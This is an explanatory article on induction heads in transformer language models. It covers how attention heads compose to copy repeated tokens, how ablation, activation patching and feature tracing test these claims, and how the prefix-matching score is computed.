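# Induction heads: where reading attention patterns agreed with causal tests

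## What an attention head does and how claims about it are tested

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the word or word-piece the model has just read and raises the probability that whatever followed it then will follow again. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the component in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* after finding it in models of only two layers, and they reported that large models also form many induction heads. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a network performs by examining its internals. Induction heads have a particular standing in that field because researchers can compare where the head attends, which anyone with access to the model can display, with how the model's predictions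 change when someone interferes with the head.

### From text to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments of text from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models discussed here). A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, the surname Dursley can become "D", "urs" and "ley".

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream is always the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Attention layers consist of several heads that run in parallel, and only these layers move information between positions. The other layers, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process each position separately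 and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only differences between logits matter, since adding 1 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. It is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 3.0 if it gave it one twentieth.

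Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply one head's output by the unembedding to see how much that head adds to each logit (setting aside a rescaling step that most models apply). This is the head's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the logits without passing through later layers.

### One head, one step

Suppose a model has read "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Durs" and must predict the next token. Each head multiplies the residual stream at the current position, the second "urs", by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the stream at this position and every earlier one by a matrix W_K to get a key for each. The dot product of the query with each key is that position's score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Three positions scoring 4, 1 and 1 would get weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. These weights are the head's attention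 pattern at the current position.

What the head then writes depends on two further matrices. W_V turns the stream at each position into a value. The head averages the values according to the attention weights, multiplies the result by W_O and adds it to the stream at the current position. Writing x(j) for the residual stream at position j, and leaving out a constant by which real models divide the scores, the whole operation is:

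A(i, j) = softmax over j of [ x(i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x(j) ]

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j)

The first line determines where the head attends and involves only W_Q and W_K, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. The second line takes the attention pattern as given and determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. It involves only W_O and W_V, the OV circuit. To justify this separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice, recording all the attention patterns on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. In a model with only attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the nonlinear part of attention is the computation of the patterns, which are now fixed.

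Two heads could therefore have identical attention patterns while one raises the logit of the token it attends to and the other lowers it. A large attention weight also does not guarantee a large output. When nothing matches their query, many heads attend to a resting position, often the first token of the text, where the value vector tends to be small. The head then attends strongly to a token but moves almost nothing from it, so Elhage and colleagues often display attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector.

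### The induction rule

Induction heads are named for the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], which means that if token B followed token A earlier in the text, predict B when A appears again. An Alignment Forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, shows a small model's attention patterns on the phrase "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". Here A is "urs" and B is "ley", and two of the model's heads attend from "urs" back to the previous "ley". An induction head can attend to the token *after* the earlier match only because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already marked each position with the token before it.

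The rule does not depend on what A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English is no help. A head must show both halves of the behaviour, which researchers measure with a prefix-matching score for where the head attends and a copying score for what it writes. The rule gives the wrong prediction when A is followed by something new. Olsson and colleagues found that as induction heads formed during training, models became much better at predicting the repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", where both earlier instances of "Mrs" had led to "Dursley".

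### Whether attention weights explain anything

An attention layer gives each word of the input a weight, and the weights sum to one. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the heavily weighted words are the ones responsible for the output. They used recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text in sequence, with an attention layer on top. They compared each word's attention weight with how much the prediction responded to small changes in the word, and with how much it moved when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the rank correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also changed the weights directly. In one negative review, the model attended heavily to "waste", but weights favouring "was" gave practically the same prediction.

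Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence from correlations but not the evidence from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that compute them, so no trained model had produced those patterns. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, forcing uniform weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter did train whole models that kept the predictions and changed the attention, but a simpler network made to use the resulting weights mostly performed poorly. They concluded that whether attention is explanation depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account or a faithful one, true to how the model reached its output. They conceded that anyone who wants the one faithful account should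 be cautious.

The question began with this exchange, but the results do not transfer directly to language models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the matter as still contested and notes that the early studies dealt largely with classifiers. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement (about 0.65 on the same reviews) in a simple network that processed each word on its own, and suspected that the trouble lay in recurrent states, which blend information from many words. This diagnosis also applies to transformers, because the residual stream blends information too. After the first layer, a head that attends to the position of "ley" reads whatever earlier heads have written there, as well as the token itself.

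Much of the confusion comes from running together three different claims about a head:

- The head looks there: its attention pattern puts high weight on a certain position.
- The head matters: the model's predictions change if someone removes it.
- The head matters because it looks there: the change comes from losing what the head fetched from that position.

Displaying a head's attention pattern settles only the claim about where the head attends. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), a certain attention pattern in models trained on strings of brackets predicted which models would apply a hierarchical rule to unfamiliar strings, yet ablating that attention made the models *more* hierarchical. In a further experiment on 59 models, removing the target heads had almost no effect in either direction. The paper presents the bracket case as proof that an attention pattern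 can predict a behavior without causing it, but does not claim that this is common.

### Removing a head

Researchers test whether a head matters by removing its output and measuring the change, a procedure called ablation. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a collection of texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different input.

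The choice between zero and mean ablation affects what a result means. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head wrote the same vector on every text, mean ablation would therefore have no effect, but zero ablation might have a large one, because the later layers were trained with that constant present. Zero is also not a special value for a network, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and a head's output may never have been zero in training. Some of the damage may therefore reflect an unnatural internal state more than a lost computation. The two methods sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language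 Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

Comparing the effect of removing a head with the effect of removing random heads is essential but not sufficient. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) gave GPT-2 small four common words followed by the first three again, and measured the log-probability of the fourth. Huang first had to correct the ablation code. It used a natural way of programming "zero out this head", but it acted after W_O had already mixed the heads together, and the resulting ranking of heads was almost unrelated to the correct one (a correlation of 0.057). After the correction, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability by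 0.41 nats on average, which multiplies the probability of the right word by about 0.66, compared with an average drop of 0.03 nats for randomly drawn heads.

These five heads therefore matter for a simple form of induction, but three of them are in the model's first layer, and they cannot be induction heads because an induction head needs the output of an earlier head. Huang does not claim that the five compute induction, and found no robust evidence that they matter more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found a similar problem across six tasks and five models, after identifying the heads and MLP blocks most important to each task. Removing a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set under one selection method, and by 5.4 points more under the other. MLP blocks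 made up much of these sets, so the result bears less directly on individual heads, but it shows why the claim that a component matters to the model is weaker than the claim that it matters specifically for copying.

Ablation can also miss heads that matter. If two heads do the same job, removing either may change little, and some models contain backup heads that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost. A small effect from removing one head is therefore poor evidence that the head does nothing.

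### Replacing what a head computes

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal value, and inserts it into a run on a second prompt that differs in one respect. For example, the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" differ only in the landmark. If inserting a head's output from the Louvre run moves the prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris", that output carries information about the landmark. A common measure is the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", which doesn't change when a component raises all city names equally.

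The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Inserting a value from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, which is the same operation as resample ablation, tests whether the normal value was necessary for the behaviour. Inserting a normal value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. If a later head depends on both an earlier head and something else, corrupting the earlier head breaks the behaviour, but restoring only that head does not repair it. If two heads back each other up, restoring either one works, but corrupting only one has no visible effect. Both tests measure only the effect of differences between the chosen prompts, so they miss a head that responds to something the prompts share.

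Ordinary patching lets the inserted value affect everything downstream, whereas path patching restricts its effect to a chosen route, such as from one head's output to the keys of one later head. Researchers can therefore tell whether a head acts on the logits directly or through another head, but only for the routes they think to test.

Testing the claim that a head matters because of where it attends requires intervening on the attention pattern itself. Attention knockout blocks a head from attending to chosen positions and leaves its other weights alone. If blocking the earlier "ley" does as much harm as removing the whole head, and blocking other positions does little, the claim is well supported. Pattern-preserving ablation removes a head's output while holding every attention pattern in the model at its original value, so it measures only the head's effect on what later heads and the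 logits receive. If a previous-token head contributed only by steering an induction head's attention, this test would show no effect from removing it, even if induction failed without it.

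## How two heads together produce the induction pattern

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token before it. In "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Durs", the previous-token head marks "ley" with "urs", so the induction head attends from the second "urs" back to "ley".

### The circuit, step by step

The previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it, whether or not anything in the text repeats. The circuit then works as follows:

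1. At "ley", the previous-token head attends to "urs" and adds a vector to the residual stream that records "urs" as the preceding token.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a key at every position. Its W_K reads the directions in which the previous-token head writes, so the key at "ley" represents "urs".
3. At the second "urs", the induction head computes a query from the current token. The query also represents "urs".
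4. This query has a large dot product with the key at "ley", and softmax puts most of the attention there.
5. The induction head's OV circuit reads the token "ley" at that position and raises the logit of "ley".

After the first step, the residual stream at "ley" holds information about both "ley" and the token before it, "urs", and the model has to keep the two apart. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains how it does this using features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable properties. The previous-token head turns a feature X into a separate feature, prev(X), which means that X was present one token earlier. The induction head's QK circuit matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key, and its OV circuit turns X into say(X), a feature that makes the model output X. The key can therefore use prev("urs") while the OV circuit copies "ley" from the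 same position.

The algebra is short. Write e(t) for the vector of token t, W_OV for a head's W_O W_V and W_QK for its W_Qᵀ W_K. Once the previous-token head has run, the stream at position j is roughly

x(j) ≈ e(tⱼ) + W_OV(prev) · e(tⱼ₋₁)

and the induction head's score for position j, seen from position i, contains the term

e(tᵢ)ᵀ · W_QK(ind) · W_OV(prev) · e(tⱼ₋₁)

This term depends on the current token and the token *before* position j, but not on the token at position j. If the product of the two weight matrices gives large values for identical tokens and small values for different ones, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token.

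The match has to be strong because all positions share a fixed total of attention. In a text of 500 tokens where all other positions score 0, a matching position gets about 10% of the attention if it scores 4 and 86% if it scores 8.

### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the stream at each position contains only that position's token and perhaps its place in the text. Olsson and colleagues point out that a head there computes its score for "ley" from "ley" and the current token, so the score cannot depend on the "urs" in between. Adding more heads to the same layer does not help, because they run in parallel and cannot use one another's output.

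One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in such a model raise the logit of the token they attend to, and that they attend to tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the training data. Such a head might attend from "urs" to "ley" if it had learned that the two often go together, but it would fail on a pair of random tokens. These models come closest to induction with words that the tokenizer splits in some contexts but not in others. For example, when the current token is "R", some heads attend to an earlier " Ralph", which is a single token that includes the leading space, and predict "alph".

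Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. According to their bound, as stated in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), a one-layer model can complete every such pattern only if the product of its number of heads, their dimension and the bits of numerical precision grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model can do this with a fixed number of heads of fixed dimension and precision that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the length, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the text is long. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the lower bound on this product for a one-layer model, but adds only a constant number of bits of precision to a two-layer one.

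The proof is a communication argument, which also shows where one layer falls short. Suppose one person holds a list of n bits and another wants to know bit i. If the first person can send only one message and does not know i, the message must be about n bits long. An induction text can encode this problem. Each bit follows a slot, the second person puts a marker in slot i, and the text ends with the same marker, so the correct next token is bit i. In a one-layer model, what each bit contributes to the final position depends only on that bit, its place and the final marker. The first person can therefore add up these contributions without knowing where the other marker is, and send only the totals. If the model always answers correctly, the totals must amount to about n bits, and their size is set by the number of heads, the dimension and the precision. With a second layer, the first person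 can no longer compute the totals without knowing i, because the first layer may already have written the marker's presence into the position after it.

The theorem concerns growth with length, so it does not rule out a large one-layer model that handles short texts. The same paper also cites earlier experiments in which one-layer models were difficult to train on the task, while two-layer models could learn it.

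### Measuring the link between two heads

Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when an earlier head's output changes a later head's keys, Q-composition when it changes the queries, and V-composition when it changes the values. K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes only what information it moves.

They measure K-composition from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For an earlier head h1 and a later head h2, the measure is

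‖W_QK(h2) · W_OV(h1)‖ / ( ‖W_QK(h2)‖ · ‖W_OV(h1)‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is 0 if the later head's keys ignore every direction in which the earlier head writes, and it can never exceed 1. Even unrelated matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. Transposing W_QK(h2) gives the measure for Q-composition, and putting W_OV(h2) in its place gives the one for V-composition. Most pairs of heads score low. A head typically reads and writes in a small part of the residual stream (64 dimensions out of 768, for example), so two heads can easily avoid each other.

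Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of their two-layer model showed significant K-composition with just one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. They later found that a bug had made their code measure how far a later head's *query* draws on the directions in which the earlier head writes. An induction head needs this overlap, so the faulty measure picked out induction and hid other links. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as strong as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would let them match on more than one token. Under the extended rule in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, if Y came just before the current token, the head searches for a position that had Y two tokens earlier.

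A high score shows that there is a channel between two heads, but not what passes through it. A head could read the previous-token information and use it for something other than matching. Elhage and colleagues therefore also checked in the weights that the combined matrix tends to match tokens with themselves. They did this in models without MLP layers. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that they could not yet reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers.

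### A second route to the same pattern

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 also appears to build induction heads through a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism, which moves positions instead of token identities. In "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Durs", suppose the first "urs" is at position 4. An earlier head attends from the second "urs" back to the first and copies the position vector for 4 into the stream at the current position. The induction head's query weights then shift 4 to 5, so the head attends to position 5, which holds "ley". This is Q-composition because the earlier head changes the query but not the key at "ley". *Induction heads—illustrated*, an online walkthrough, explains that position vectors often have a wave-like structure, so a weight matrix can move them one place forward by rotating them.

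The route works only if the model puts position vectors into the residual stream, where a head can copy them. GPT-2 does this, but the models that Elhage and Olsson trained do not, and neither do models with rotary position encoding, a popular method that applies position only when computing queries and keys. A model might compute positions itself and store them in the stream, but the walkthrough reports no known evidence that induction heads arise this way. It also says the position-based version seems harder to form.

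Heads in some newer designs may have even less position information to copy. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a small model with latent attention, which computes keys and values from a compressed copy of the stream. At layer 12, they used a simple classifier to predict which of 16 stretches of the text a token was in. It was right 22% of the time from the compressed copy and 37% from the full stream, against 6% by chance. All five of the model's induction heads are in layer 12, and its previous-token heads are mostly in earlier layers, as K-composition requires. But S and colleagues did not test whether the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads.

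The induction head has the same attention pattern in both routes, but the earlier head attends to the previous token in one and to an earlier copy of the current token in the other. A researcher who sees only the induction head's pattern cannot tell which circuit produced it, and could easily remove the wrong supporting heads when testing the circuit.

### What the attention pattern leaves out

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not why. For induction heads, the pattern is an unusually poor guide to the cause, because the attended token has almost no effect on the attention it receives. Olsson and colleagues call information about that token "quite irrelevant" to the pattern, although the head needs it for copying. If "Dursley" became "Dursten" throughout the text, the head should attend to "ten" just as it attended to "ley".

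Elhage and colleagues draw the same lesson, calling induction heads an "object lesson" in how a naive reading of attention can be both very informative and misleading. For a fair number of tokens, one can explain the model's prediction by pointing out that an induction head attended to an earlier token and predicted its return. But the head relies entirely on the previous-token head to find that token, so someone who did not know about K-composition would misunderstand what the previous-token head is for and would not know how the induction head chooses its target. More generally, Elhage and colleagues say that in models with only attention layers, the naive reading is correct for heads that act in isolation, and the three kinds of composition are how it can go wrong.

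They add that gradient-based methods could miss the hidden step too. These methods estimate an input's importance from how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A position's attention weight *a* changes with its score at a rate of *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. As an induction head's attention weight on "ley" approaches 1, a small change in the key matters less, and the method gives less credit to the "urs" that produced the key.

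### Interventions on the hidden step

If an induction head needs the previous token in its keys, then supplying it by other means should make the previous-token head unnecessary. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a "smeared key" architecture, in which each head's key at position j becomes a mixture of two ordinary keys:

new k(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

Each head learns its own mixing weight s, between 0 and 1, during training. With s = 0.2, a query for "urs" that would score 10 against an ordinary "urs" key gets 2 from that match at "urs" and 8 at "ley", so one head can produce the induction pattern that otherwise takes two.

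They trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys and otherwise left the training unchanged. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In ordinary models with two or more layers, this difference jumps from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, when their induction heads form. Ordinary one-layer models never make this jump. With smeared keys, one-layer models could form induction heads and made the jump too, and two-layer models made it earlier than usual.

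This is good evidence that access to the previous token is what one-layer models lack. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary models work, because smeared keys are available to every head throughout training and may help with things other than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context learning, and they caution against inferring too much about large models.

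The complementary test is to remove the previous-token heads from a finished model. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, did this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three open models. OLMoE has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion for each token. Xu selected heads whose attention to the previous token was at least 100 times what uniform attention would give and was the strongest of six standard patterns. Each of the 2,000 test sequences was 256 tokens long, contained a random pair A B and ended in a second A. The model succeeded if its top prediction was B.

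| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Accuracy fell, as the two-head account predicts, but the low starting accuracies limit what the drops show. OLMo 1B initially got only about 20 of the 2,000 sequences right. That is far above chance, since there were 9,900 possible tokens, but general damage can make a model fail a task it can barely do. Accuracy also measures only whether B was the model's top prediction, so it cannot distinguish a small loss of support for B from a complete one.

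The controls are a further weakness. In OLMoE, removing random heads accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost. Xu also reports the same three control figures for a separate ablation of induction heads, which involved fewer heads and different layers, so the controls may not properly match the previous-token heads. The effects of removing random heads can also be erratic. In a related check on Pythia 1B, nine random draws of heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36%, and Xu could not find a consistent reason for the highest figure.

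The result is also hard to tie to K-composition for two reasons. In OLMo and OLMoE, but not in Pythia, some of the removed heads were also among those Xu had identified as induction heads. Xu also measured the final prediction, not whether the induction heads stopped attending to B. The smeared-key experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the keys need the previous token. The ablation adds rough evidence that larger trained models depend on previous-token heads.

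### Tracing an attention score to features

Neither intervention explains why a head attends to a certain word in a certain sentence. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for this at Anthropic. They first train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate the residual stream as a sum of a few active features, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them. Because an attention score multiplies the streams at two positions, it then splits into one term for each pair of features:

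score(i, j) = Σ over f, g of [ a_f(i) · a_g(j) · v_fᵀ W_QK v_g ] + remainder

Here a_f(i) is the activation of feature f at position i, and v_f is the feature's direction. The remainder covers bias terms and whatever the autoencoders don't reconstruct. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the attended position, contribute most to the attention score.

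Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier method held attention patterns fixed, so it could show only that the model had attended to the first "Sally". The new method shows that the induction heads responsible combine a general search for names with a more specific search for the names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", as the previous-token head does in the simple circuit. The induction heads' attention scores came mainly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt". This suggests a more selective rule than attending to whatever followed the same word earlier, although the analysis left out the influence of position.

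They then tested the explanation by turning down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in the relevant heads, only where those features entered the attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

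The literal rule is still present in this larger model. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, as the two-head circuit predicts. The match between names of aunts and uncles contributes separately to the same attention score. An attention pattern would show only one large weight on "Sue".

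*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that looser forms of induction can differ from literal copying only in what they match. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The match involved features for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break.

The method explains the score at one position at a time, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores at all positions compare. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of positions that received little attention, but have no automatic way to find which of those positions mattered. The features can still reveal causes that aren't apparent from the tokens. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had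 attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head depended on K-composition in the same way as an induction head, though it was not one itself.

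## Measuring where the head attends: the prefix-matching score

A simple way to look for induction heads is to give a model a block of random tokens repeated twice and see which heads attend from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. The prefix-matching score, which some papers call the induction score, is the average attention a head gives to those tokens. Computing it takes only ordinary runs of the model. Olsson and colleagues could therefore score heads at 200 points in the training of each of 12 small models, and at 14 or 15 points for six larger ones. They ablated heads only in the small models, because ablation requires a separate set of runs for every head.

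### The formula

Suppose a block of N random tokens fills positions 1 to N and a second copy fills positions N + 1 to 2N. As Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) define it in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, the score is

score = 1/(N − 1) · Σ A(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where A(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. The token at position i first appeared N positions earlier, so the token that followed it then is at position i − N + 1. The sum leaves out the last position, because what followed that token's first appearance is the start of the second copy. The score lies between 0 and 1.

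In this example, the model reads the block "kite plum fog tin" twice. At position 5, the second "kite", the target is "plum" at position 2. At positions 6 and 7, the targets are "fog" at position 3 and "tin" at position 4. The table gives invented attention weights on these targets for three heads.

| Head | "kite" to "plum" | "plum" to "fog" | "fog" to "tin" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong induction head | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
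| Previous-token head | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Head that spreads attention evenly | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The previous-token head puts 0.95 of its attention on the position just before the current one, which is never a target here, so almost nothing is left for the targets. The last head divides its attention equally among the five, six or seven positions it can attend to. It scores 0.17 without matching anything, because the text is so short. For longer blocks of N tokens, such a head scores about 0.69/N, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A score of 0.1 would therefore be below this baseline with a block of four tokens, but well above it with a block of 100.

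### The original procedure and later variants

Olsson and colleagues introduced the score with a slightly different test. They drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeated the block four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. They averaged each head's score over 10 such examples.

On [A][B]…[A], their target is B, the token after the first A, as their examples and the sentence after the definition show. But since a correction in September 2022, the definition has described the head as attending to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current one, which literally means whatever came before the first A. A head that attended to that token would be useful for reciting a list backwards. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, looked for backward-copying heads in models of up to one billion parameters. The highest score they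 found was about 0.04, although they had trained some of the models on reversed copies.

Using four copies also raises the question of how to count attention to several targets. By the third copy, each token has appeared twice before, and a head may divide its attention between the two tokens that followed those appearances. If Olsson and colleagues had averaged all these weights separately, even a perfect head could not have scored above 0.5, because each token in the block has six target weights across the three later copies (one, then two, then three) but only three units of attention to share among them. They report scores as high as 0.94, so they presumably added up the weights at each position before averaging across positions. With two copies, each repeated token has only one target, so both methods give the same score.

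Because the tokens are random, heads can't use the learned associations that let heads in one-layer models copy without induction, and the next token can be predicted only from the repetition. The start token is included because many heads attend to it when nothing matches. Olsson and colleagues note that without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real text got unusually low scores on the test sequences, perhaps because they attend differently when a text begins with an arbitrary word.

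Most later versions use two copies, but block length varies widely. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) keeps the start token and averages over 40 sequences with blocks of 50 tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, measures attention to the position 99 places back, which is the target for a block of 100. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also uses blocks of 100 and averages over 128 sequences. The last column below uses the formula to calculate the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly. For the four-copy version, it assumes that the weights on several targets are added.

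| Version | Tokens in block | Copies | Score for even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Fedorchenko and Alumäe | 50 | 2 | 0.014 |
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | 100 | 2 | 0.007 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | 0.0007 |

The score also depends on the kind of token. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) scores the heads of SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech, on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. High-scoring heads were distributed similarly across the model in all three cases, but their scores differed. Low or middling scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

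### Heads that look a fixed distance back

In all of these versions, the copies have equal length and follow one another directly, so the target is always N − 1 positions back. On a grid of the attention pattern, with a row for each current position and a column for each attended position, an induction head produces a diagonal line. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows this line in a small transformer trained on a synthetic copying task. A head that always looked N − 1 positions back, regardless of the tokens, would produce the same line and get a perfect score.

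Changing the block length reveals whether a head simply attends a fixed distance back. Suppose a head always puts 0.9 of its attention 24 positions back. With blocks of 25 tokens it scores 0.9, and repeating the block four times makes no difference, because the most recent target is still 24 positions back. With blocks of 40 tokens, the target is 39 positions back, so the head's score is at most 0.1. An induction head would score about the same on both. Another check is to measure attention 24 positions back on random tokens that never repeat. The fixed-distance head would still attend there, but an induction head would have no earlier occurrence to match.

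Heads like this are possible in principle. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) analyses rotary position encoding, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between two positions. With a suitable rotation, a head can give position j, seen from position i, the score

C · cos(g(i − k − j))

which is highest when j is exactly k positions back. Here g is the angle of rotation per position, and C sets how strongly the head prefers its target. The cosine comes close to its maximum again at some other distances. With limited numerical precision, the head can therefore single out the right position only in texts up to a certain length.

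Trained models seem to use this ability mainly over very short distances. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for heads that put at least 10% of their attention, on average, at one fixed distance, using 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each. The strong cases it reports are all at distances below five tokens. At distances above 1,000, average weights were only about 0.001. The short-distance heads kept their pattern on random tokens because their queries or keys barely varied from one token to the next, so position almost entirely determined where they attended.

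A fixed-distance head is therefore unlikely to pass for an induction head in these models when the block has 25 tokens or more. With five or fewer it easily could, and with two the target would be the previous token. Models that encode position differently, such as GPT-2, need a separate check. Varying the block length requires only a few more runs and no new method.

### A counterpart in the weights

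Olsson and colleagues also measured prefix matching from the weights. An induction head of the simplest kind relies on K-composition with a previous-token head, so its weights should favour a match between the current token and the token that the earlier head has copied forward. They tested for this as follows:

1. For every head k in an earlier layer, they measured its average attention to the previous token on a sample text. Call this p(k).
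2. They multiplied the weights of head k with those of the head under test to get a matrix with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount added to the attention score when the current token is the row's token and the token before the attended position is the column's token.
3. They added up these matrices, weighting each one by p(k), so that heads resembling previous-token heads counted most.
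4. They took the trace of the result, which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal, where the row and column stand for the same token.

In the notation used earlier for the two-head circuit, the measure is

trace = Σ over k of p(k) · Σ over t of [ e(t)ᵀ · W_QK · W_OV(k) · e(t) ]

where t runs over the whole vocabulary and W_QK belongs to the head under test. The trace also equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which is why Olsson and colleagues describe it in those terms. A large positive value suggests that the head attends to positions where the preceding token matches the current one.

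The trace alone does not prove that the head matches selectively. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a matrix with 5s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has a trace of 15. So does a matrix with 5s everywhere, which adds the same amount to every score and so gives the head no preference.

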